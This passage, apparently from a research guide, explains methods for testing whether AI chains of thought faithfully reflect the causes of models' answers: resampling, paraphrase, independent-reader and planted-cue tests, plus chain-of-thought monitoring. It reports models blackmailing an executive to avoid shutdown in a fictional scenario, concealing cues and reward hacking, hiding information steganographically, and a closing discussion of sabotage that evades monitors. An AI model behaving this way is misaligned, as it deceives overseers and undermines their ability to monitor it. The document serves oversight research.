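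*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) used a gradual version of this test. The researchers removed the hint from a model's prompt, then gave the model longer and longer portions of the text it had written after seeing the hint. The hinted answer usually became more common little by little, so no single sentence was responsible.

### Resampling a sentence many times

A researcher can find out which sentences matter by keeping the text up to a certain point and having the model write the rest again several times. The model picks each token partly at random, so the continuations usually differ. The text before that point is the same each time, so this is close to a randomised experiment.

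Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this 100 times for each sentence. They used a reasoning model with 14 billion weights and ten mathematics problems that it solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time. They then compared the final answers that followed the original sentence with those that followed a sentence of different meaning:

importance = Σ p′(a) × log (p′(a) / p(a))

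The sum runs over all answers, p(a) is the share of continuations that end in answer a with the original sentence, and p′(a) is the share when a different sentence replaces it. If there are only two possible answers, and one appears 80% of the time with the original sentence and 30% with the replacement, the importance is about 0.58. If replacing the sentence makes no difference to the shares, the importance is 0.

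One problem asked how many binary digits are needed for 66666 in base 16. The model first leaned towards 20, since each of the five digits corresponds to four binary digits, but the leading binary digit is a zero and doesn't count. In its thirteenth sentence, the model decided to convert the number to decimal first, and the correct answer, 19, became much more likely. A truncation test misses the effect of this sentence, because a model that has to answer right after it has not done the conversion yet.

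The two methods therefore identify different kinds of sentence as important. Forced answers pick out calculations, where the result first appears, while resampling picks out plans and changes of approach, after which the calculations often follow almost automatically. The plans are probably more useful for understanding why the model took one route and not another.

Resampling can still underestimate the importance of a step that the model repeats. Suppose a chain contains "36 − 7 = 29" and a later sentence checking the subtraction. Removing either sentence leaves the answer at 29, so each seems unnecessary, even if removing both would change the answer. A model may also restate an idea after a researcher removes it. Macar and colleagues therefore resample until the idea no longer reappears, and count how many attempts that takes. The comparison may not be perfectly fair, since runs that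 never return to the idea may also differ from the others in other ways.

Macar and colleagues applied the method to a fictional scenario in which an AI learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Four reasoning models sometimes blackmailed him. Some of their chains contained sentences about the importance of their own survival, which a reader would naturally take as the motive. These sentences disappeared after one to four attempts to remove them, and their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. With two equally likely outcomes, 0.002 corresponds to a shift from 50% to about 53%. Sentences in which the models planned the blackmail were more important. Macar and colleagues don't conclude that the models had no concern for survival, since such a concern could affect their behavior through the activations without appearing in a sentence.

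The same scenario shows that artificial edits can mislead. Sentences that people wrote to discourage blackmail hardly changed how often it occurred, and neither did sentences from other models or from other runs of the same model. Sentences of similar meaning, selected from what the model itself produced at that point, had a much larger effect and in some cases stopped the blackmail entirely. If a handwritten edit has no effect, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model ignores its text.

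The main drawback is the amount of compute required. The chains in *Thought Anchors* had 144 sentences on average, so testing every sentence with 100 continuations each would take 14,400 continuations for an average chain. An evaluator could start with every tenth sentence, then test the sentences in between wherever the answers shift.

### Tasks that require writing

All of these tests are more informative when the model can't do the task without writing. Lanham's assistant answered 96% of the easy science questions correctly without text, so text could add little to its accuracy. When a calculation is too long for the network's layers to complete on their own, the answer is much more likely to depend on what the model writes.

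The relevant difficulty is how hard a question is for the particular model. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that answers with and without text agreed mostly on questions where the model already held a strong belief. Before testing for dependence, an evaluator should ask every question without letting the model write any text first. If a model answers 100 of 200 questions correctly this way and 190 after writing, at least 90 of the correct answers came only with the text. The evaluator should analyze those questions separately, because including the easy ones would dilute the result.

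Such a set of questions doesn't stay difficult for long. Redwood Research's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* estimated that, without any reasoning text, Claude Opus 4.5 could solve half of the math problems that take a person about 3.5 minutes, and that this time had been doubling every nine months. These figures are rough because the model itself estimated how long people would need.

Developers can also deliberately train a model to depend less on its text. *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) trains a model to use only part of its text to give the answers that an earlier copy gave after reading all of it. This saves computation, but it should also lower the area above the curve. An evaluator who relied on the earlier model's result would overestimate how much the new model needs its text, even if the text looked the same.

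## Test whether the ordinary meaning does the work

A system can depend on its text without using what the text says, as the refund module did when its output depended on which of two phrases with the same meaning was used. An evaluator can test for this by rewording the text while keeping its meaning, by changing the meaning and comparing the result with a prediction, or by giving the text to a reader that wasn't trained with its writer. These tests matter because researchers have built models that need their intermediate text even though it is unrelated to the problem.

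### Traces from the wrong maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Before giving a path, a model wrote a trace, a record of a search. The training traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm that keeps a list of squares it could explore and always picks the one with the lowest sum of steps taken so far and estimated steps remaining. Each entry in the trace records the algorithm adding a square to the list or closing it, with those two numbers. A program can therefore check a trace entry by entry, which isn't possible for ordinary reasoning in English.

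The models had about 380 million weights and were trained from scratch on 500,000 mazes. One model learnt from mazes, correct paths and correct traces. For another, Valmeekam and colleagues kept the same mazes and paths but shuffled the traces, so each trace described the search of an unrelated maze. A third saw only mazes and paths.

On new mazes of the same type, the model without traces found a valid path 10% of the time, the model with correct traces 80%, and the model with mismatched traces 83%. On another type of maze, with randomly placed walls, the success rates were 56% with correct traces and 89% with mismatched ones. The models with mismatched traces never wrote a trace that was valid for the maze they were given. If they had used their traces in the ordinary sense, they would have given paths through the wrong maze.

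Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the consistency of the traces matters more than their meaning. When they mismatched only some of the traces, accuracy fell at first, then recovered as the share of mismatched traces approached 100%.

The model trained on correct traces may still have used them. When it found a valid path through a familiar type of maze, its trace was valid 98% of the time. But across all five types of test maze, about 8% of its traces followed every rule of the search and led to a different path from the one the model then gave. Finding out what a trained model relies on requires an intervention, because training on mismatched traces only shows what a model can learn to do without.

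It is also risky to generalise from small models trained from scratch. Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, a much larger model that had already learnt from ordinary text, using 50,000 mazes and traces written in English:

| Training examples | Valid paths, same type of maze | Valid paths, mazes with long corridors |
|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Correct traces | 100% | 99.3% |
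| Mismatched traces | 98.0% | 76.6% |

They consider these results largely consistent with the earlier ones, because the model trained with mismatched traces did far better than the original Qwen model, which found about 1% of the paths. But training on paths alone improved it just as much, so the mismatched traces seem to have contributed nothing. In the mazes with long corridors, correct traces added about 21 percentage points. In cave-like mazes, however, the model did best with paths only (62%), followed by correct traces (53%) and mismatched traces (38%).

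A model already trained on English may be more likely to use the meaning of its traces, since it doesn't have to learn what the words mean from the mazes. A result from one model on one task can't establish this, but it is a good reason not to assume that a large model uses its reasoning the way the small ones did.

### Computation behind a row of dots

The extra positions that filler provides can be enough to make a hard problem solvable. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed this with a model of only 34 million weights. The model received a list of multi-digit numbers and had to say whether the digits of any three of them sum to a multiple of 10 in every place. The numbers 41, 38 and 31 qualify, because 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 and 1 + 8 + 1 = 10.

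With 12 inputs, a model that produced a row of dots before answering was right every time. A model that answered immediately was right about 66% of the time, close to guessing on this task, even after five times as many training steps.

The dots worked only after training in which half of the examples contained useful sums in place of the dots. The model could compute all of those sums at the same time. A model trained on dots alone scored about 71% on a slightly longer list, no better than answering immediately. When each step in the training examples depended on an earlier one, the model also failed to learn to use dots in eight of nine attempts.

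The theoretical reason for this is that every dot is the same token, so writing one can't carry an intermediate result back to the bottom layer. Dots let a network do more calculations in parallel, but not more in sequence. An evaluator can therefore choose a task with a long series of dependent steps, such as tracking the order of five cards through hundreds of shuffles. If writing makes such a task possible, the extra positions alone are unlikely to explain why, although the words could still form a private code.

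Filler also helps some large models other than Claude Opus 4.5. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) found that filler between the question and the answer raised accuracy on short systems of equations from 31% to 61% for DeepSeek V3 and from 18% to 36% for Kimi K2. Neither model had special training to use filler, though the prompts included five worked examples with it. Another large model, Qwen 3 480B, gained a little on one task and nothing on addition.

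Brauer and colleagues also tested whether the activations at the dots affected the answer. They paired questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" with others that added the same number to a different fact. They then ran DeepSeek on one question while replacing its activations at the dots with those from the other, which left the visible row of dots unchanged. With 100 dots, the model gave the other question's answer 13% of the time. When it didn't, that answer still typically rose from about 96th to 11th most likely among the possible next tokens.

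This doesn't imply that large models use ordinary reasoning text as filler. When DeepSeek wrote out its reasoning on the equations, each intermediate value became detectable in the activations just before the model wrote it. With dots instead, the values were spread across the row of dots. Brauer and colleagues compared the two only visually and on a single task, but the difference suggests the model was doing something different when it had words to write.

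### Reasoning that becomes hard to read

The small maze models learnt their traces by imitation. Reasoning models are also trained with reinforcement learning, which, as *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) points out, usually rewards only the solution, not the text before it. The policy gradient argument explains why such a reward doesn't ensure that the text keeps its meaning, but not how much meaning a model will lose.

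In the maze experiments, the change in trace validity differed greatly between models. Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of the model trained on correct traces and mazes with randomly placed walls from 56% to 89%, but the share of its valid paths that had valid traces fell from 81% to 43%. For the model trained on the other type of maze, accuracy rose from 80% to 90% and trace validity stayed at 97 to 98%. A rising score therefore doesn't show whether the intermediate text is becoming more or less accurate.

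Large models can also drift towards text that is hard for people to follow. In 2025 DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero, which it had trained with reinforcement learning and no human-written examples of reasoning, mixed languages and was often difficult to read. For a later model, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language and found that performance fell slightly. The mixing may have helped a little, or the added reward may have competed with the reward for correct answers. A bilingual reader might have followed the mixed text without trouble, in which case the text kept its meaning even though most people would find it harder to read.

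To find out whether odd passages contribute to an answer, a researcher can remove them, replace them with filler of the same length, or replace them with a plain rewriting of what they seem to mean. Suppose a model answers 80% of the questions correctly with its original text. Some possible results are:

| Passages removed | Replaced with filler | Replaced with plain rewriting | Likely explanation |
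|---|---|---|---|
| 79% | 79% | 79% | The passages contribute little |
| 60% | 79% | 79% | The model needs the extra positions |
| 60% | 60% | 79% | The model uses the content that the rewriting preserved |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | The passages contain something that the rewriting missed |

The researcher should compare different versions of the text for the same question. Comparing questions with and without odd passages could be misleading, because a model may write more odd passages when a question is hard. The passages would then seem to cause mistakes that were due to the question's difficulty.

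Unlike odd wording, reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text would not alert a reader that something may be wrong. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) say in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* that nobody has yet observed such hidden reasoning in a production model.

### The paraphrase test

If a system uses text for its meaning, other words with the same meaning should lead to the same result. The paraphrase test has five steps:

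1. Choose cases in which the result depends on the text. A system that ignores its text would pass the test every time.
2. Have a person, or a model with separate training, reword each text several times, changing the sentence structure as well as the words.
3. Have somebody else check that every fact, number and expression of doubt has survived.
4. Run the system on the reworded text with the original input, and run it again on the original text equally often.
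5. Compare how often the result changes in the two sets of runs.

The repeated runs in the fourth step show how many answers would have changed without any rewording.

In the complaints system, a paraphraser that chose between the two phrases at random would close the gap in refund rates without changing what any summary meant. The gap must therefore have come from the original wording.

When Lanham and colleagues reworded their assistant's chains of thought, accuracy stayed nearly the same on almost every task, which was evidence against a private code in the wording of that model's reasoning. But accuracy would also stay the same if rewording turned ten right answers into wrong ones and ten wrong answers into right ones, so it is better to compare the answers one by one.

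Rewording only the beginning of a chain of thought weakens the test, because the model may return to its own phrasing when it continues. To test whether the finished text affects the answer through its meaning, a researcher should reword all of it and have the model answer immediately.

A system can fail the paraphrase test without having a private code. The paraphrase may have lost information, for example by turning "nine days late" into "over a week late", or its unfamiliar vocabulary may have confused a small model. Confusion tends to make results worse in no particular direction. With a code, one wording consistently leads to one result, and the writer chooses that wording for a particular kind of input. An evaluator would find both of these regularities in the complaints system.

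Passing the paraphrase test is also limited evidence, because a signal carried by the choice of facts would survive rewording. The test can show that the system depends on wording when it shouldn't, but the evaluator still needs to check whether changing the meaning changes the system's output when it should.

### Change the meaning and predict the result

For this test, someone edits the text to change its meaning, and a person who hasn't seen the system's output writes down what the system should do if it takes the words in their ordinary sense. The researcher runs the system only after that. Geiger and colleagues used the same logic when they predicted what a network would output after they swapped its activations.

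A single edit can be deceptive. Suppose the refund module pays only when a summary contains "arrived late", and an evaluator changes "The parcel arrived late" to "The parcel arrived on time". The refund disappears, exactly as predicted, and the evaluator might conclude that the module uses the meaning. Two more summaries would correct that impression:

| Summary | Prediction from the meaning | Actual result |
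|---|---|---|
| The parcel arrived late | Refund | Refund |
| The parcel was delayed | Refund | No refund |
| The parcel arrived on time | No refund | No refund |
| There was no delay | No refund | No refund |

The predictions are right in three cases out of four, but a module that never paid anyone would get two out of four, and the one failure reveals the code. An evaluator should therefore write several versions of each meaning and check where the predictions fail as well as how many succeed.

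Predictions are more informative when they are unlikely to come true by accident. A confused system may easily switch from yes to no, but if someone changes a number in a calculation and the system gives the exact new total, it has almost certainly used that number. With a numerical rule, the evaluator can test a series of values. If the shop refunds parcels that are more than seven days late, the evaluator can vary the delay in the summary from one to 14 days, and the system should give refunds from the eighth day onwards.

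Changing the parcel's colour alters what a summary says, but it should not affect the decision under a sensible refund rule. Other edits should affect the decision even though they hardly change the wording. "The parcel did not arrive late" differs from "The parcel did arrive late" by one word, and a module that only checks for "late" would treat them the same.

If an edit has no effect when one was predicted, the system may have detected that the edited text conflicts with its input and corrected it, as many reasoning models do. Correction is harder at a natural-language bottleneck, where one module sends text to another that can't see the input, so the test gives its clearest results there.

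### Modules that didn't match their names

Words are especially likely to lose their ordinary meaning when a system's parts learn together. An early example came from neural module networks, which were popular before large language models. These systems turn a sentence into a short program and carry it out with small networks called modules. To check the sentence "All the dogs are black" against a picture, the program finds the dogs and counts them, then picks out the black ones, counts those and compares the two numbers. Being able to read the program is useful only if the module named "find" actually finds things.

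In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) tested this on questions about pictures. People marked the objects each module should select in 536 examples, and the researchers scored how closely the module's selections matched. A perfect match would score 1, but the system could reach at most 0.89 because it could choose only among boxes that another program had drawn.

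The basic system judged 71% of the sentences correctly but scored only 0.11. In one picture it correctly rejected the claim that all the dogs were black, although its "find" module had missed one of the dogs. The module had learnt to do some of the filtering too. Training had rewarded only the final true-or-false answer, which was still right.

Subramanian and colleagues traced the mismatch to several causes and made a change for each:

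| Version of the system | Sentences judged correctly | Match with the modules' names |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible counting module | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Very simple counting module | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, with earlier training on labelled objects | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| The same, with irrelevant words hidden from each module | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The flexible counting module had access to the picture's features, so it could do the finding and filtering itself, and training did little to make the earlier modules do either. Its replacement had fewer than 300 weights and could do little more than count. Training on labelled objects gave the "find" and "filter" modules feedback on their own outputs.

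Hiding words was necessary because a language model's activation for one word also reflects the words around it. For one sentence that mentioned llamas eating, the "find" module should have selected the llamas but selected none, apparently because it was searching for llamas that were eating. It found them once the word about eating was hidden.

The best version lost 2.5 percentage points of accuracy and still reached only about half of the possible score. On questions about written passages, feedback on individual modules improved the match without reducing performance. It also helped with new types of question, raising the score from 32 to 78 out of 100. But in the picture task, the more faithful versions didn't handle new types of sentence any better, so developers can't always expect making modules match their names to improve accuracy.

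### How a shared language drifts

When modules exchange sentences, the same freedom can change what the sentences mean. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained models to bargain in English over books, hats and balls. Each model first imitated human conversations and then practised through reinforcement learning. When both partners kept learning, their language moved away from human English, so Lewis and colleagues kept one partner fixed and gave the other more human conversations to imitate after every four rounds of practice.

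Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, studied drift in a simpler game. A speaker and a listener see the same two pictures, and the speaker has to describe one of them so that the listener can pick it out. Both receive a reward when the listener chooses correctly. Lazaridou and colleagues distinguished three types of drift, which a picture of a girl called Jenny and a bear can illustrate:

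- Structural drift is a loss of normal grammar, as in "bear Jenny bear fire".
- Semantic drift is a change in what words refer to. The speaker might write "Jenny is next to a dog" whenever there is a bear.
- Pragmatic drift leaves the sentence fluent and possibly true, but the speaker and listener come to understand it differently from a person. They might use "Jenny is smiling" to pick out the picture with a bear, although she is smiling in both.

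The first two are fairly easy to detect. A language model trained on ordinary text will assign broken grammar a low probability, and a person can compare the words with the picture. Pragmatic drift, such as the code in the late-delivery summaries, passes both checks. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), a review of this research, attributes this kind of drift to the speaker and listener adapting to each other.

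Lazaridou and colleagues found that training the whole speaker model on rewards made it lose some of its ordinary language. They also tried leaving its language skills unchanged and training it only to choose among 20 captions it had already produced. This keeps the grammar intact, but it can't rule out pragmatic drift. Telling two pictures apart takes one bit, and a choice among 20 captions can carry more than four, so the choice could identify the picture regardless of what the caption says.

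Another possible remedy is to train the parts on more varied tasks. In *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021) used a strategy game in which one model writes instructions, such as to build a certain kind of unit, and another carries them out. For each kind of instruction, they measured how often the second model built something other than what the instruction named, then added up these rates. The total would be 0 if the model always built the right thing. It was 2.98 after joint training on one version of the game and 1.98, about a third lower, after training on three versions with different rules. A private meaning that suits one set of rules is presumably less useful under others. They proved that such training can remove semantic drift completely in a much simpler signalling game, but a good deal of it remained in the strategy game.

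Drift also occurs in images. CycleGAN, a 2017 image system, contains one network that can turn a photograph into a map and another that turns the map back into a photograph. Training rewards the networks for producing a map that looks real and for recovering the original photograph from it. A real map leaves out most of what a photograph shows, so the second network shouldn't be able to restore it all. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu et al., 2017) found that the first network was hiding the missing details in the map, in a form the second network could use but people couldn't see.

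Each network did what its training rewarded, and the map looked fine. A successful round trip shows that the information got through, but not that it was in the part people can read. Natural language autoencoders also learn from a round trip, with text in place of the map, so accurate reconstruction doesn't show that the text's ordinary meaning carried the information.

### The independent reader test

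A private code works only for readers who know it, so the independent reader test replaces the component that was trained alongside the writer with a person or a separately trained model. The new reader gets the text, along with the same task and additional information as the original reader, but no examples of how the writer uses its words. If the new reader does about as well as the original, the text probably works through its ordinary meaning.

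The result needs a baseline, because a reader may do quite well without the text. One way to score it is:

share recovered = (independent reader − baseline) / (original reader − baseline)

Suppose the original listener in the picture game chooses correctly 97% of the time, and a person reading the same descriptions chooses correctly 81% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the listener scores 47 points above chance and the person scores 31, or about two thirds as much.

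That may be too generous to the writer. Lazaridou and colleagues had people play the game with captions that other people had written. On difficult pairs of pictures, listeners were right 81% of the time when the caption was a random one for the correct picture, and 97% when the speaker had deliberately chosen a caption to tell the two apart. These figures come from only 50 rounds per condition, but they provide a better baseline. If a trained speaker's descriptions bring people to 81%, they help no more than a random caption for the correct picture, and anything the training added would be available only to the speaker's partner. Since people reached 97% with well-chosen captions, a low score isn't just a sign that the game is too hard for them.

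In the negotiation experiments, the effect of reinforcement learning depended on the partner. A model's average score rose from 5.4 to 7.1 points out of 10 against the fixed model it had practised with, but fell from 4.7 to 4.3 against people. People may have understood the trained model's offers and refused them, rather than misunderstood them. It reached a deal with them only 67% of the time, down from 77% before the training, though it scored slightly higher than before when it did reach one. Lewis and colleagues noted that wording unlike a human's could also reflect a different bargaining strategy. An evaluator could check whether people understood each offer by asking them to restate it before they decide whether to accept it.

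An independent reader can also work out the answer from its own knowledge instead of from the text. To check for this, the evaluator can remove the crucial information from the text and see whether the reader still gets the answer. Brauer and colleagues ran a similar check using questions about the atomic numbers of two chemical elements. They decoded lists of words and numbers from the activations behind the dots and had a language model interpret them. This interpreter named both hidden numbers in 82% of cases. When they replaced those two numbers in the lists with random ones, it was still right in 39% of cases, probably because the lists contained pieces of the elements' names.

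Independence is a matter of degree. Two language models from different companies were trained on much of the same internet text, and two copies of one model share everything learned before the copying. A model may therefore pick up an association that no person would notice. Human readers avoid this problem but are slow and may miss something that is actually in the text, so using both is sensible. If a separate model does much better than people, the evaluator should find out what it relied on before calling the text clear.

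Developers who can train a system twice can also swap modules between the two versions. Suppose a second complaints system starts with different random choices and happens to use "was delayed" as its signal for a refund. Each system, on its own, refunds 90% of old customers and 10% of new ones. If the second system's refund module reads the first system's summaries, it refunds 10% of old customers and 90% of new ones. Modules that used the ordinary meaning would have treated the two groups alike both before and after the swap.

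The exchange can miss a code if both systems have settled on the same one. With two phrases to choose from, that would happen about half the time. It would happen more often if both systems started from the same weights, because the same small initial difference could grow in each. Training five systems from separate starting points would help, because if each picked one of the two phrases at random, the chance that all five agreed would be one in 16.

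## Look for causes the text leaves out

A reader may understand every word of a text in its ordinary sense and still miss a cause that the text leaves out. The loan model, for example, uses the income it writes about but never mentions the postcodes it excludes. Tests that alter the text, like those of Lanham and colleagues, can't reveal the postcodes. An evaluator has to alter the input and check whether the text accounts for the change in the result.

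### Planting a cue

The usual way to do this is to plant a cause in the input:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a different option, such as a remark that a professor favours C.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to that option.
4. Count how many of the chains of thought in those cases give the cue as a reason.

Researchers usually call the resulting share a faithfulness rate. Of the six claims, it bears on completeness, and only for one cause.

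Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they arranged the answers to a prompt's worked examples in a positional pattern, or attributed an answer to an authority, and the models followed these cues without mentioning them. According to the post *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, this refuted the simple picture in which a question affects the answer only through the text.

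In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of cue. Young reports that when a cue had changed the answer, it was acknowledged in 25% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains of thought and 39% of DeepSeek-R1's. Chains that left out the cue tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. When reinforcement learning taught models to exploit such cues for reward, any mention of this appeared in their chains of thought less than 2% of the time.

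### Subtracting the changes that chance would produce

A model's answers vary from run to run, so some would switch to the cued option even without the cue. Counting those switches as concealed influence makes the text seem less faithful than it is.

Suppose a researcher asks 100 questions with four options each, and the model's first answer is never the cued option. With the cue added, 30 answers move to the cued option and 20 move to one of the other two. The cue doesn't explain those 20, which come to 10 per option. If chance moves answers to every option equally often, about 10 of the 30 would have moved anyway, and the cue caused the other 20. Say 12 chains mention the cue. The uncorrected rate is 12/30, or 40%, and the corrected rate is 12/20, or 60%. In general:

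corrected rate = m / (s − o / (n − 2))

Here m is the number of chains that mention the cue, s is the number of answers that switched to the cued option, o is the number that switched to some other option, and n is the number of options.

The formula fails when the cue points to the right answer, because chance changes are not spread evenly across the other options. A model that got a question wrong once may well get it right on a second attempt. Suppose the model first answered all 100 questions wrongly, and with the cue 40 answers become right while 10 move to other wrong options. The formula subtracts 5 and attributes 35 changes to the cue. But if 20 answers also become right when the researcher repeats the questions without the cue, the cue caused only 20 of the 40. With 14 mentions, the rate is 40% by the formula and 70% by the direct comparison. A safer method is to ask each question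 several times without the cue and count how often the answer changes.

### Measurements on newer models

Young gave similar cues, always pointing to a wrong answer, to 12 open-weight reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Across 498 questions, the share of influenced chains that acknowledged the cue ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of the difference. Two models with 32 billion parameters acknowledged the cue in 56% and 81% of influenced chains.

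The kind of cue mattered a good deal, and so did the method of counting:

| Cue | Answers that switched | Acknowledged, according to a judge model | Acknowledged, according to keywords and a panel of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer before | 650 | 36% | 69% |
| A professor believes it | 2,034 | 54% | 97% |
| It appears in data attached to the question | 1,531 | 70% | 60% |
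| The grading program expects it | 2,829 | 78% | 81% |
| It comes from an answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79% | 88% |

The two methods differ most on chains that mention the professor. The keyword method accepted any chain with a phrase such as "the professor believes", while the judge model assessed whether the chain relied on that belief to reach its answer. A chain can mention the professor and then give seemingly independent reasons for the same option. An evaluator should decide in advance whether that counts as an acknowledgement.

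Young doesn't subtract chance switches, but the results allow a rough estimate. A sixth cue, which only moved the target answer to the top of the list and so barely hinted at it, saw 186 of 5,976 answers switch to the target. If chance produced all of those switches, and equally many for each of the other cues, subtracting them would matter most for cues that rarely change the answer. The rate for the model's supposed earlier answer would rise from 36% to about 50%, while the rate for the stolen answer key would rise only from 79% to 84%.

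Even for a single model, the rates are hard to compare between experiments. Young found a rate of 75% for DeepSeek-R1, while Chen and colleagues found 39%. Young suggests that the newer cues were more explicit, that the judge was more generous and that the model may have been updated. The higher rates therefore don't establish that reasoning models became more open between 2025 and 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the reasoning text of GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

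A user who sees only the final answer learns much less than someone who reads the chain of thought. By a simple keyword count, about 87% of the chains in Young's experiment mentioned the cue, but only about 29% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but final answers are also much shorter, and the prompt did not ask for a list of influences.

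Whether a model acknowledges a hint may also depend on whether the hint is helpful or harmful. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 95% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. Perhaps a model that has been given the right answer can easily find a valid argument for it, and then writes only the argument.

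### What a missing mention means

Other tests often disagree with the cue test. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* found that, in some models, more than half of the chains that the cue test flagged as unfaithful were faithful according to the other tests. When models could generate more text, the share of chains that mentioned the cue rose to as much as 90% in some settings.

The same paper found that cues the text never mentioned could still change the answer by changing what the model wrote. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to write three sentences about the strengths of option C and none about the others, and those sentences might then lead it to choose C. The text would affect the answer but be incomplete, because it leaves out why the model favoured C.

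Removing the cue but keeping the chain of thought, as Macar and colleagues did, helps show whether the cue acts through the text or bypasses it. If the model still chooses C, the text was enough to carry the cue's influence. If it returns to its original answer, the cue had to be present as well. In the first case, a reader who wants to correct the model's reasoning can find the one-sided argument in the text.

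### Contradictory answers to ordinary questions

A planted cue can't show how often unmentioned causes affect everyday questions. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) used no planted cues in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They asked models whether Buffalo, New York, has a larger area than Lota, Chile, and in a separate run whether Lota has a larger area than Buffalo. A model that argues for "yes" both times is probably responding to something other than the two areas.

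They built 7,400 such pairs and collected ten answers to each question. A pair counted only if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards "yes" or "no" across the whole group of similar questions, and the errors went in the direction of that lean. These conditions exclude most random mistakes.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered "yes" in 25 of 25 runs to a question comparing the release dates of two films, and in 23 of 25 runs to the reverse question. It had no reliable release date for one of the films and supplied different dates in the two cases. In another pair of questions, a model used the area within the city limits when arguing that a city was smaller, and a larger measurement when arguing the opposite. Each chain looks reasonable, and a reader can see the problem only by comparing the two.

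Arcuschin and colleagues interpret this as a model reaching an answer first and finding reasons afterwards. They acknowledge that the wording of the question may instead affect which facts the model recalls, and that the model may then reach its answer by reasoning from those facts. They found that the activations already contained part of the bias before the reasoning began, which supports their interpretation. Under either interpretation, the text leaves out the influence of the wording.

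An early version of their paper reported contradictory pairs at rates of 16% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking and 5% for DeepSeek R1. They later revised the rates sharply downwards, so those figures shouldn't be used as estimates. Refusals also complicate the count. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was allowed to think for longer, it produced more contradictory pairs, partly because it stopped declining questions it lacked the information to answer.

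### Cues that take work to use

Someone watching for dangerous behaviour may not need to know everything that influenced a model's output. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) examines whether the chain of thought contains enough information for developers to monitor a model in practice. It argues that a model can respond to a simple cue without writing anything about it, but has to use its chain of thought when the cue is complicated.

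METR tested this on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B. It gave the models math problems they had failed in all ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer. The answers were whole numbers rather than multiple-choice options, because METR doubted that Anthropic's correction for guessing worked in every case. A correct answer therefore almost certainly came from the clue.

The 131 clues varied in difficulty. The easiest stated the answer outright. A harder one, in a note about changes to a program, gave the answer as the number of characters in a line of Latin plus 4,002. METR estimated how likely each model was to solve each clue without writing anything. If the estimate was 1% or less, the clue counted as requiring a chain of thought.

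METR also used two definitions of faithfulness. Suppose the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the chain attributes the multiplication to a dream, works out 16, adds 7 and answers 23. It gives a false source for the sum but shows the whole calculation. This chain is unfaithful under the strict definition, which requires it to acknowledge the clue, but faithful under the relaxed definition, which also accepts a chain that shows every major step.

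The models were unreliable by the strict definition, even with difficult clues, but METR found only three possible failures by the relaxed definition in 21,272 runs where the clue required a chain of thought.

METR then gave OpenAI's o3 model the problem, the chain and the output, but not the clue, and asked whether the solver had used a clue. o3 detected 99.3% of the runs that had, and did almost as well with trivial clues. This is probably because the problems were too hard for the solver, so a correct answer without a real solution was easy to notice. With easier questions, or matters of judgement, a model could write a convincing argument for whatever the clue suggested.

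The detector also raised false alarms on 3.8% of runs without a clue. If one run in 1,000 used a clue, 10,000 runs would include ten that did. The detector would probably flag all ten, along with about 380 runs without a clue, so people would still have to check about 390 runs to find the ten.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many clues more than 85% of the time, so METR wrote a rather unnatural prompt to make the models use them. METR acknowledges that this prompt could also have made the models mention the clues more often. It tried other prompts designed to make the models hide their reasoning, and reports that the results held up under modest pressure of this kind.

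The post *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* finds a similar difference between simple and complex cues in 11 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also finds no clear relationship between how often a model follows cues and how often it conceals them. A model that rarely follows cues may therefore still conceal the ones it does follow.

Omitting a professor's opinion from the text is a very different failure from omitting a plan. An opinion can change an answer within a single run of the network, so the model doesn't have to write it down. To sabotage a large program, a model has to keep track of what it has already changed, what it still has to change and how to avoid detection. If it did this and its text contained no trace of the plan, either it could do far more within its activations than anyone expected, or the text contained a private code.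 In both cases, reading the text would no longer be a dependable way to catch planned misbehaviour.

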